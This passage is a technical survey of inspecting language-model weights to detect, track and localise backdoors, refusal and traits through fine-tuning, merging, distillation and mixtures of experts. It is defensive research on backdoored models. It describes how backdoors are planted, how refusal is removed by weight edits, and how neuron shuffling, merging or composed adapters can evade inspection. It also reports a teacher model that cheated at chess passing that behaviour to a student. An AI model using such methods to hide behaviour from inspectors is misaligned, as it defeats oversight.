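Kabra and colleagues measured how often the oracle scored a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 93% of the time for the main kind of backdoor. At a threshold that caught 94% of these backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean models. The oracle scored 81% across four kinds of backdoor and 74% on the hardest. The best hand-built statistic beat the oracle on the main kind (93% to 89% in the test that compared them) but scored only 45% on another kind.

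The oracle seems to rely more on unusual statistics in the weights than on what the weights compute. Kabra and colleagues had trained a language model to calculate the outputs of tiny transformers from their weights, with ordinary code to combine the steps. Starting the oracle from that model made it worse at finding backdoors overall (73% instead of 81%). The transformers also had only about 2,000 weights each, and Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in weights this way would take too much computing power for models with more than a few million weights.

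### A one-page summary of the change

Bulut used a language model with no special training. In an earlier pilot, Bulut had given such a model the weights of small language models and let it write its own analysis code. The analysing model picked out the backdoored model in 17 of 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of 17 when given models one at a time. It often found the changed output without identifying it as a backdoor.

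The later study therefore gave the reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, more context. In the study's setup, a team trusts a base model and receives an update, a version fine-tuned by a supplier. The team also has a brief that describes what the update should change. The reviewer reads the brief, six sample tasks with answers, and one page about the weights, and decides whether the update does anything relevant to security that the brief does not cover.

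A fixed script writes the page without running any text through either version. The page has two tables. The first lists tokens that line up with the strongest directions of change in each layer. The second covers only the last layer's MLP, but covers its whole change. For a token from the sample answers, the script passes the token's vector e through the old MLP and the new one and computes

d = MLP₁(e) − MLP₀(e)

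Apart from a normalisation step, the script then takes the dot product of d with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The table lists the five tokens that the update raises most. The script repeats the calculation for 115 tokens.

Bulut's main backdoor makes the model write code that contacts addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". In the second table, the row for "test" then has "invalid" at the top. That row's score, which measures how far it stands out from 22 clean fine-tunes, isn't unusually large. In one example it was 9.9, within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 for the top rows of the clean fine-tunes, so the reviewer has to recognise that a new word has appeared where a web address ends.

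The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates. When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, so it had been relying on the right evidence. When the brief allowed the new addresses, it flagged only one.

The method is much weaker outside the case Bulut designed it for. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 updates that sent requests to another new destination and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address. It flagged only 6 of 15 that added a request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Another language model proposed two more harmful rules, and the reviewer flagged 2 of the 16 updates that followed them. The base model in all these tests had just 270 million weights. In a small trial with a one-billion-weight model, the reviewer flagged 9 of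 9 updates with the main backdoor and none of 27 clean ones.

The language model's accuracy comes mostly from the page it reads. A short rule-based script that looks for a new word in a web address also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of tests, the script averaged 88.8% accuracy and the language model 92.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The language model adapted better to the larger base model, where the script wrongly flagged 17 of the 27 clean updates. But a smaller open-weight reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates, so some models have trouble interpreting the page.

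The reviewer also flagged none of 48 backdoored low-rank adapters. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last MLP stayed the same and the second table was empty. This result shows a gap in the page, but doesn't show that adapters are unreadable. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that turns directions in the residual stream into text. When given the output direction of an adapter with a backdoor triggered by a word such as "violin", the model reproduced the hidden output word for word in 85% of cases and its meaning in 90%. Those adapters had rank 1, the lowest possible, so there was little to search through, whereas Bulut's adapters had rank 8 or 16 and changed every layer.

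### The same reviewer with a test that runs the model

Bulut then gave the reviewer a page of results from a simple test. The test runs the base model and the updated model once on each of the six sample tasks with its correct answer, for twelve runs in total. A script lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely at some point in the answers to at least three tasks. None of the tasks contains the trigger.

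| Updates | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Chance could explain the difference for full fine-tunes but not the one for adapters. The result also weakens a standard argument for weight inspection, that a test can't reveal a backdoor without its trigger. Bulut's backdoors made "invalid" slightly more likely even when the trigger was absent, which a tester can detect by comparing probabilities but not by only reading the model's answers. If the word's probability rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, it will almost never appear in an answer, but the comparison will show a tenfold increase.

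Weight inspection could still be better for backdoors that leave no such trace. Bulut did not test either method against an attacker who knew about it, or against a backdoor that affects only tasks unlike the six samples. Such a backdoor might not show up on either page, because both depend on the sample answers.

Inspectors can also read the weights and run the model. Bulut describes concurrent work in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could do both with models of 8 to 31 billion weights. Astra caught 73% and Opus 56% of 114 models with a backdoor planted by editing a few neurons. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged one and Opus flagged two. Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it declared none of them clean.

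### When the weights add nothing

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, compared reading weights with running the model, using much simpler networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. They planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk of death that rises once a laboratory value passes 6, and had GPT-6 Astra look for it.

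With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. It became unreliable at 3,457 weights, finding one kind of relationship in only one of three runs. With a calculation tool, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and never reported a relationship in 21 runs where none existed. It did just as well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions and not its weights.

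Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to calculate mattered and access to the weights did not. This is convincing for their networks, which take at most 20 numbers as input and respond to them smoothly, so anyone with a calculator can test them by changing one or two inputs at a time. A language model's trigger might be any phrase, so the same approach might never find it. The study therefore does not test the case where weights should help most. Liu and Yang also mention a similar study in which a language model with no tools and a limited number of queries did worse than one that read the weights, so an inspector who can run only a few tests has more to gain from reading them.

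One of the smaller experiments reordered the hidden units in two networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which changed the stored numbers but not what the networks computed. Astra still found the same relationships, which is encouraging for weight inspection. Reordering would make a list of neuron labels useless, but it doesn't necessarily stop a reader that works out what the weights compute.

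### Searching for the trigger

A page like Bulut's can show what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that looks for the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, but it works by running the model.

The scanner relies on three patterns that Microsoft found in backdoored models. First, these models tend to repeat fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. Second, when the trigger is in a prompt, the model attends to it almost separately from the rest of the text, and the model's output becomes much more predictable. Third, a partial or garbled trigger often works too, so the search doesn't have to find the exact phrase. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects.

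Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some fine-tuned with adapters. The announcement describes the scanner as effective, with few false alarms, but gives no rates to compare with Bulut's. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the trigger produces insecure code, which can take many forms.

Kabra and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that some behaviours can be planted so that no efficient test will trigger them. This result limits testing but leaves open whether an inspector could find such behaviours in the weights.

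### How many flags would be correct

About one in eight of the updates in Bulut's main test had a backdoor. Backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice, so a much larger share of flagged updates would be false alarms.

Suppose that one update in 1,000 is backdoored and a company reviews 100,000 updates. At Bulut's rates, the reviewer flags 40/47 of the 100 backdoored updates, or 85. It also flags 7/320 of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 2,185. The share of flags that are correct is

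85 / (85 + 2,185) = 3.7%

or about one in 27. This is still useful for deciding what to examine next, since an unreviewed update has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being backdoored. Each flag also comes with a specific finding that a person can check. But a company that rejected every flagged update would wrongly reject about 26 for each backdoor it stopped. For the weight oracle, which caught 94% of backdoors and flagged 20% of clean models, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

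Bulut's test that runs the model appears to do better. It would produce about 98 correct flags and 624 false ones, so about 14% would be correct. But the estimate of false flags is based on only one false alarm among 160 clean updates. The actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, in which case the test's flags would be no more reliable than those from the weights.

Asking the same reviewer again wouldn't help much, since it gave the same verdict on all 31 pages that Bulut had it review a second time. It might be better to act only when both methods flag an update, as they did for 39 of the 47 backdoored updates. If their false alarms were unrelated, both would flag only about 14 of the 99,900 clean updates, and about 86% of double flags would be correct. Nobody has tested that assumption, and it may well be wrong, since an unusual but harmless change could cause false alarms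 in both.

For half of the flags from weight reading alone to be correct, the reviewer could flag at most about one in 1,170 clean updates. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this standard would require testing the reviewer on about 3,500 clean updates without a single false alarm, 11 times as many as the 320 in Bulut's main test.

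## Following a behaviour through further training, merging and distillation

The methods described so far inspect a model once. Marking the weights behind a behaviour helps to track it over time only if the mark still predicts the behaviour after a developer has trained the model further or a user has merged it with another. Some marks survive these changes, but a mark can remain in the weights after it has stopped predicting what the model does.

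### Arithmetic with weights

The best case for tracking comes from Fierro and Roger, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They fine-tune two copies of a model on answers to simple questions. One copy learns from answers written under an instruction to show some trait, such as flattery, and the other from answers written under the opposite instruction. Neither copy sees the instruction itself. If the copies end up with weights θ₊ and θ₋, the direction for the trait is

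w = θ₊ − θ₋

The subtraction cancels whatever both copies learned equally, such as the format of the answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a similar subtraction for writing styles in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*.

Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. On questions unlike the training examples, changing the weights this way altered flattery more effectively than adding a direction to the activations. It changed the content of the answers as well as their tone.

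Fierro and Roger follow a model's training by computing the cosine between w and τ, the weight difference that the training produced. WeightWatch applies the same measure to activations. They tested this with a direction for "evil" on models fine-tuned on data that causes emergent misalignment. Apart from a few odd cases, the cosine distinguished these models from others fine-tuned on control data, without anyone having to find a prompt on which the models misbehaved.

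This success is real but narrow. Fierro and Roger doubt that a developer could decide what to do from a single, possibly unreliable number. They used low-rank adapters because full fine-tuning worked less well for monitoring. The method would also miss misalignment that a model reasons its way into while running, if training had not encouraged a misaligned character.

The cosine also depends on everything else the model learns. If fine-tuning adds the trait with strength 1 and unrelated, perpendicular changes with strength 3, the cosine is 1/√10, or 0.32. If the unrelated changes have strength 10, the cosine falls to 0.10, although the model has gained just as much of the trait. A threshold chosen on short, narrow fine-tunes could therefore miss the trait in long, varied ones.

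### A mark that outlasts the behaviour

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested what happens to a known change in the weights. They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion weights so that the models stopped refusing harmful requests. If d is the direction for refusal, with length 1, the edit changes each matrix that writes to the residual stream to

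W′ = W − d dᵀW

so that it no longer writes anything along d. In two of the models they removed only part of this component. They then fine-tuned all the weights on a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the answers were refusals.

The average refusal rate was 90% before the edit, 6% after it and 61% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning restored only about 1% of what the edit had removed. An inspector who checked the edit would have found it almost intact, even though the models had largely gone back to refusing.

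The result depended on the training. After reinforcement learning from human feedback on another dataset, the refusal rate was still only 7%. Glass and colleagues also made an edit that shortened answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61. After the instruction training, which contained little that opposed this edit, the average rose to 69, though two of the five models lost most or all of the effect.

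Glass and colleagues think the models got around the edit by using other pathways. That is plausible and fits with how quickly pruned models relearned harmful answers, but the 1% figure doesn't rule out that the models were using the old direction again. If a matrix originally wrote to d equally from 4,096 input directions, each would account for 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, of the length of the removed component. If training restored 1% of that length, all for the one input direction that harmful requests activate, it would bring back about two thirds of the original signal for those requests. Removing d again after fine-tuning would show whether refusal still depends on it, but Glass and colleagues did not try this.

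### Merging as addition

People merge models to combine their abilities without further training. If two models come from the same original θ₀ and have weight differences τ₁ and τ₂, the simplest method, task arithmetic, gives

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

With both λ's at ½, this is the average of the two models. Other methods alter the differences first. TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of them, about one marked change in ten survives, at ten times its original size. *EverTracer* (2025), which tests these methods, warns that a thief can use merging to erase a fingerprint, a hidden identifying behaviour that a developer trained into a model.

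Even merging models by simply adding their weight changes can make it hard to tell how much of each trait the merged model has. Suppose the weights have only two dimensions, with evil along a = (1, 0) and flattery along b = (0.6, 0.8). The two directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. An inspector measures each trait by taking the dot product of the total weight change with that trait's direction.

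| Evil added | Flattery added | Total change | Reading for evil | Reading for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | −1 | (0, −0.8) | 0 | −0.64 |

The model with a lot of added flattery and no added evil gets a higher evil reading than the model with only evil added. In the last row, training against flattery reduces the evil reading to zero, even though evil was added.

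An inspector who knows that only these two traits are present can work out the amount of each by solving two equations. But a third trait pointing along (0.89, 0.45), added on its own with strength 1.8, would also produce the total (1.6, 0.8), and the inspector can't tell from the total which explanation is right.

Real models have far more dimensions, so unrelated traits need not overlap like this, but related traits often do, at least in activations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared the directions of seven traits in several models. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and willingness to be corrected tended to point the same way, and away from those for flattery, power-seeking and confidence. An inspector could easily mistake a change in one of these traits for a change in another.

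### The same network with its neurons reordered

Subtracting or averaging two models makes sense only if each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other. A network with two neurons shows what happens if it doesn't:

y = 3 ReLU(2x) + 5 ReLU(−x)

For x = 1 the output is 6, and for x = −1 it is 5. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the output weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3). All four stored numbers change, but the network computes the same function. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones would suggest that the network had been completely retrained. Averaging the two copies gives input weights of (0.5, 0.5) and output weights of (4, 4). The merged network outputs 4 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1, so it behaves differently from the two identically behaving networks it was made from.

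Two models trained from different random starting weights don't have their neurons in the same order, so a label for neuron 300 in one can't be used for neuron 300 in the other. Fine-tuning normally keeps the original model's neuron order, which is why weight arithmetic works.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) measured how much an attacker could hide by reordering neurons. They shuffled the MLP neurons in fine-tuned versions of four models with seven or eight billion weights each. The cosine similarity between each version and its original fell by more than 93%.

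An inspector who has the original model can undo a shuffle by using software to pair each neuron with the most similar one in the original and carry the labels across. Thakur and Khoury tested a method of this kind on small networks, and it still identified every related pair after they had shuffled and rescaled the neurons. Pairing restores the labels but can't show whether they are still accurate after further training.

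### Tracing a model's ancestors

Tests for whether two models share an ancestor are much more developed than methods for tracking a behaviour. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, pair each neuron in one model with its closest match in another. If one model descends from the other, most neurons pair with the neuron in the same position. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random, so the probability of a result arising by chance can be calculated exactly.

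Among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. One descendant had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor.

Shuffling defeats this version, so Zhu and colleagues also designed a more robust one. A shuffle has to move a neuron's two sets of input weights together, so the test pairs the two models' neurons twice, using the responses of a different set to ordinary text each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. It can also compare individual layers, and identified which layers of Llama-3.1-8B the developers had used to build the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The inspector has to run both models to use this version.

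Thakur and Khoury avoid pairing neurons by multiplying an MLP's two matrices. If P is the matrix that reorders the neurons, then

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

so the product stays the same. They subtract a multiple of the identity matrix, because training gives unrelated models a similar component there, and average the cosine similarity of what remains over the layers. The table shows the scores for small language models of about 30 million weights.

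| Relation to the original model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Stored at lower precision | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with an adapter, then merged | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 0.980 |
| 30% to 70% of weights pruned | 0.937 |
| Trained on the original's outputs from new starting weights | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

The method also worked on public models. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.995, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models all scored 0.0004 or lower. A merged model gets a partial score.

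Thakur and Khoury's score requires both models to have the same depth and width, and it doesn't show which came first. In a small network, an attacker could lower the score to the detection threshold while losing only 1.5% in performance. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a model, eliminated almost all similarity under one older weight-based fingerprint, and that similarity under another stayed below 0.58.

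Even a perfect ancestry test would not track a behaviour. Removing 300 weights of typical size from a matrix of 16.8 million, about what B-TAP removed in Llama, leaves its cosine similarity to the original above 0.9999, so the test would hardly distinguish a model that writes harmful answers from a pruned copy that mostly can't. An inspector could still use the test to choose which earlier model's labels to try.

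### Behaviour passed on through outputs

Distillation can pass on a behaviour without any shared ancestry. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the student minimises

L = −log p_student(teacher's answer | prompt)

The teacher's weights don't appear in this formula, so training doesn't favour the teacher's layout. The student can reach the same answers with different neurons, a different number of layers or a different mechanism. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students predicted the same next token as their teachers 1.4 percentage points more often than other models did, but their weights looked unrelated to their teachers' weights.

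Someone who had marked a harmful behaviour in the teacher would therefore have nowhere to look for the mark in such a student. They would have to find the behaviour from scratch, and might not know that the two models were connected.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a partial exception. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

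A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that both models start with weights θ₀ and that the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ. If J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. If the student reduces its squared error against those outputs, its first step is

step = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves partly towards it. With different starting weights, the student has a different J and the guarantee disappears. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar argument in terms of structure: the student can trace odd patterns in the numbers back to a preference only if both models connect the two in the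 same way.

More dangerous behaviours can also spread this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, gave a teacher model a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They trained a student model on the teacher's number sequences, using the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each position. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names. In another experiment, training on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess raised a student's rate of attempted cheating from 10.9% to 58.3%.

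A trait that a student model picks up from its teacher can be readable in the student's weights. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on number sequences from teachers with a preference for a particular animal or colour. For each of 12,688 English words, they found a direction in the base model and measured how strongly the student's adapter writes along it. The word for the teacher's preference ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The method didn't require the training data or any answers from the student.

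The method had more trouble when the teacher was prompted to hate its subject. The highest-ranked words were then ones like "coward" and "stressful", and the subject wasn't in the top ten for any of the 19 students. A refined version found it for ten of them. The results are still impressive, but a preference for owls is a very simple trait. The experiment also doesn't show whether the trait is stored in the same place in the student's weights as in the teacher's, because the teachers got their preferences from a prompt, which didn't change their weights.

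Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning. With adapters below rank 64, the strongest singular component alone produced most of the effect, which makes inspection easier. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the prompt used in training and in 13% with an empty prompt, so a tester who left out the training prompt could miss the effect. But "artifact" seems too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million weights.

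Tang and colleagues also found that a student can pick up its teacher's preference even when the two models don't share a starting point. They used small Pythia models whose developers had varied the random starting weights and the order of the training data. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

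| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Number sequences can transfer behaviour between unrelated models, but the effect is usually weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

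When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, however, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that came from the same model. This is partly because the probabilities can reveal the preference directly, by making the animal's name slightly more likely. When the researchers removed animal names from the comparison, transfer almost vanished in one pair of different-sized models. So behaviour can also spread between models with different layouts, where a mark made in the teacher's weights would be useless.

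### A study over a model's lifetime

To find out how long marks last, researchers would have to follow the same behaviours through many versions of a model. They could train a backdoor, flattery and a willingness to give harmful answers into an open model, then mark each behaviour with B-TAP, neuron labels and weight arithmetic. They would finalise the marks before making any later versions.

They would then fine-tune the model for different lengths of time, apply reinforcement learning, merge it with other models in several proportions, and distil it into student models with the same or different starting weights. Glass and colleagues suggest varying how much of the training data opposes the behaviour, to help separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. Copies without the planted behaviours would go through the same changes, to show how often a mark gives a false positive.

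For each version, the researchers would measure the behaviour directly, using the known trigger where there is one. They would also remove the originally marked weights from one copy and newly marked weights from another. If removing the original weights reduced the behaviour as well as removing the new ones did, tracking would be possible for that kind of change. If only removing the newly marked weights worked, the behaviour would have moved, and someone would have to find it again for every release. If neither worked, the behaviour might have spread too widely for these methods to mark.

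## Models combined with experts, adapters, tools and other models

A mark can become misleading even if nobody retrains the model. Many AI systems have parts that work together differently on each request, so an inspector who understands every part may still misjudge the whole. This problem arises even within a single weight file, in models that use only some of their weights at a time.

### How a router chooses which weights to use

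In a mixture of experts, each expert is an MLP, and the router is a small matrix that gives every expert in its layer a score for each token:

r = W_r x

where x is the vector that enters the layer's experts. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into positive weights g that add up to 1. It then outputs

y = g₁E₁(x) + … + g_K E_K(x)

where E₁(x) to E_K(x) are the outputs of the chosen experts.

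Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total. The router picks eight per layer, so each token uses about 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion weights. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to pick eight experts from 128, so nobody could inspect every combination even for one layer.

A small change in the router can have a large effect. Suppose a router that picks one expert gives expert A a score of 2.0 and expert B a score of 1.9. Raising B's score by 0.2 sends the token to B, although neither expert has changed. The router's weights are in the file, so an inspector can detect a change to them. But the scores also depend on the router's input, x, which varies with the prompt, so the weights alone don't determine which expert a token goes to.

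### Whether refusal gathers in a few experts

*SAFEx* (2025) argues that safety depends on a handful of experts. The researchers record which experts are most active on harmful requests, repeat this on several samples, and keep the experts that rank highly every time. They then drop those that are also active on jailbreaks, which are the same requests rewritten to get past refusal. The table shows how often four models refused harmful requests before and after the researchers disabled the remaining experts.

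| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

These are large effects for so few experts. The test has no control with random experts disabled, but a version of the method without the repeated sampling comes close to one. Disabling the 15 experts that version picked in Qwen3 lowered refusals only to 86.6%. Qwen3 still kept about three quarters of its refusals without the 12 experts, so most of its refusal behaviour must either come from other parts of the model or be replaceable by them.

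Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found refusal more spread out. A known technique suppresses refusal by subtracting one direction, normally computed from a layer's whole output, from a model's activations. Marbut and colleagues computed the direction from a single expert's output instead, and the best such direction had 78% of the full effect on average. When they could use only experts from the layer where the normal technique worked best, the figure was 54%.

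The 78% may overstate what one expert does. An expert receives a vector that already carries signals from earlier layers, so its output could contain the refusal direction even if the expert did little to create it. Marbut and colleagues also tested the usual way of finding "safety experts", which is to look for those the router uses more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. These experts gave better directions than random experts did in GPT-OSS-20B, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE.

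One likely reason is that routers mostly follow the topic of a request, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RASET*, while refusal happens inside the experts that would have handled the topic anyway. An expert that is active on dangerous chemistry questions may therefore just be a chemistry expert, and it would be a mistake to mark it as a safety expert. Dangerous knowledge also seems to be spread across a model's experts. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) assume this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* and use further training to move the knowledge into new experts.

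Different methods also identify different layers as important. Qi and colleagues found the safety-critical weights of mixture-of-experts models mainly in the late layers. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for experts used more in successful jailbreaks than in refused requests. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the experts they selected were in the first four of 16 layers, but the average difference in use was similar in all layers. The method selected mostly early-layer experts because routing in those layers varied more between batches of prompts, so the result reflects the selection rule as well as the model.

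### Safety that depends on the route

Liang and colleagues also tested whether safety training fixes unsafe experts or only routes prompts away from them. They fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to resist three kinds of jailbreak, which raised its rate of harmless answers to between 99% and 100%. When they made the fine-tuned model process each prompt with the experts that the original model would have chosen, the rate fell to between 54% and 61%. A large part of the improvement therefore depended on the change in which experts were chosen, and an inspector who looked only at the experts would have missed that part.

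Forcing a model to use unfamiliar routes could damage it in other ways, but damage alone would more likely produce nonsense than harmful answers.

Their alternative method trains only the experts that jailbreaks use unusually often, then adjusts the router separately. After this training, resetting the selected experts to their old weights lowered the rate of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while resetting the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. This difference is weaker evidence that safety is localised than it appears, because no other experts had been trained, so a random reset mostly restored weights that were already the same. A more informative test copied the repaired experts into the original model, which raised its rate of harmless answers from 10% to 74%. Training can evidently put much of a repair into chosen experts, but these results don't show whether ordinary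 training does so.

In an extreme case, every added adapter is unsafe but the whole system is mostly safe. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 18 low-rank adapters for Mistral-7B, each only on harmful answers about one subject. They then froze the adapters and trained a router on 800 safe, informative answers. For every token, the router picks two adapters in each layer and mixes their outputs. Mistral-7B alone answered 17% of the test questions safely, and the combined system answered 91% safely.

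The router only chooses which adapters to use and how much of each, so the safe answers come from particular mixtures of unsafe adapters and the base model. In a test with one adapter at a time, the system gave safe answers 84% of the time when the router could switch adapters at every token, but the answers became unsafe when it had to choose one adapter for the whole answer.

An inspector who examined these adapters one by one would probably call them all dangerous. That judgement would be too pessimistic if a company runs the system on its own servers, but right if the weights are to be published, because anyone could then bypass the router. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful knowledge would still be there if someone did.

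### Reading all the experts at once

The reader described in the *LoRAcle* model card works on a model with 128 experts per layer. It would be impractical to give it separate directions for every expert, so a script combines them. If ΔW₁ to ΔW₁₂₈ are the changes to one of the experts' input matrices, the script computes

G = ΔW₁ᵀΔW₁ + … + ΔW₁₂₈ᵀΔW₁₂₈

and keeps the 16 strongest directions of G. A simple average of the changes would not work. If one expert changes by 1 in some direction and another by −1, their average is 0, but their squares add up to 2. The card reports that averaging weakens the signal about a hundredfold.

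The developer tested the reader on 181 fine-tuned models that were not in its training data. The score is the average loss per token on the correct answers to questions about each model, so lower is better. It was 1.80 when the reader received the right model's directions, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another model's directions. Compared with random vectors, the right directions roughly doubled the probability of each correct token on average, a difference of 0.69 in loss. The reader therefore gets information from the weights, but four of the seven places it reads in each layer are attention matrices, so the result doesn't show how much came from the experts.

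Adding up the experts also removes information about which expert a change came from and how often the router uses that expert. A change to an expert that runs once in a million tokens therefore counts as much as the same change to one that runs constantly. The router is not among the seven places, so the reader would miss fine-tuning that altered only the router.

### Many files for the same adapter

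Low-rank adapters have a different problem. The file stores B and A separately, but the model uses only their product. For any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so infinitely many pairs give the same update. For example, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (4, 6), the product has the rows (4, 6) and (8, 12). Doubling B to (2, 4) and halving A to (2, 3) changes every number in the file but not the product. With higher ranks, R can also mix the columns of B with one another, so a label such as "column 3 of B" has no fixed meaning.

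An inspector can avoid this by multiplying B and A and taking the singular value decomposition of the result, as several of the methods described earlier do. For large matrices this is slow. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, get the same answer faster. They write B = Q₁T₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂T₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

BA = Q₁(T₁T₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

For a rank-8 adapter, the matrix in the middle is only 8 by 8. It has the same singular values as BA, and multiplying its singular vectors by Q₁ and Q₂ gives the singular vectors of BA. In their test, this took 0.8 milliseconds instead of 73. Every pair of B and A with the same product now gives the same list of directions and strengths, as long as everyone uses the same rule for choosing signs.

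Han and colleagues then trained a small transformer to predict facts about an adapter from this list. Its predictions of how accurately an adapter would answer school science questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual accuracy. It was much worse at identifying which emotions an adapter's training data covered, scoring 61% where guessing gives 50%. None of the tests involved unsafe behaviour, and all used single adapters. Han and colleagues say the method does not yet cover merged adapters or systems that switch between several adapters.

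### Adding adapters together

Checking adapters one at a time doesn't check their sum. Suppose a neuron makes a model answer in French, and its activation is

ReLU(s − 1)

where s is the signal it receives. One adapter adds 0.6 to s, and so does another. Either adapter alone gives ReLU(−0.4), which is 0, so the model answers in English. Both together give ReLU(0.2), which is 0.2, and some French appears. Someone who tested each adapter separately would see no effect, and someone who read the weights would see only a modest push towards a neuron that stays off.

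The inspector could find the problem by adding the two changes and inspecting the total, if somebody has already decided which adapters to combine. But a collection of 20 adapters has more than a million possible combinations, and the result also depends on the strength at which each adapter is merged. If a user merges the two adapters at half strength, s rises by only 0.6 and the neuron stays off.

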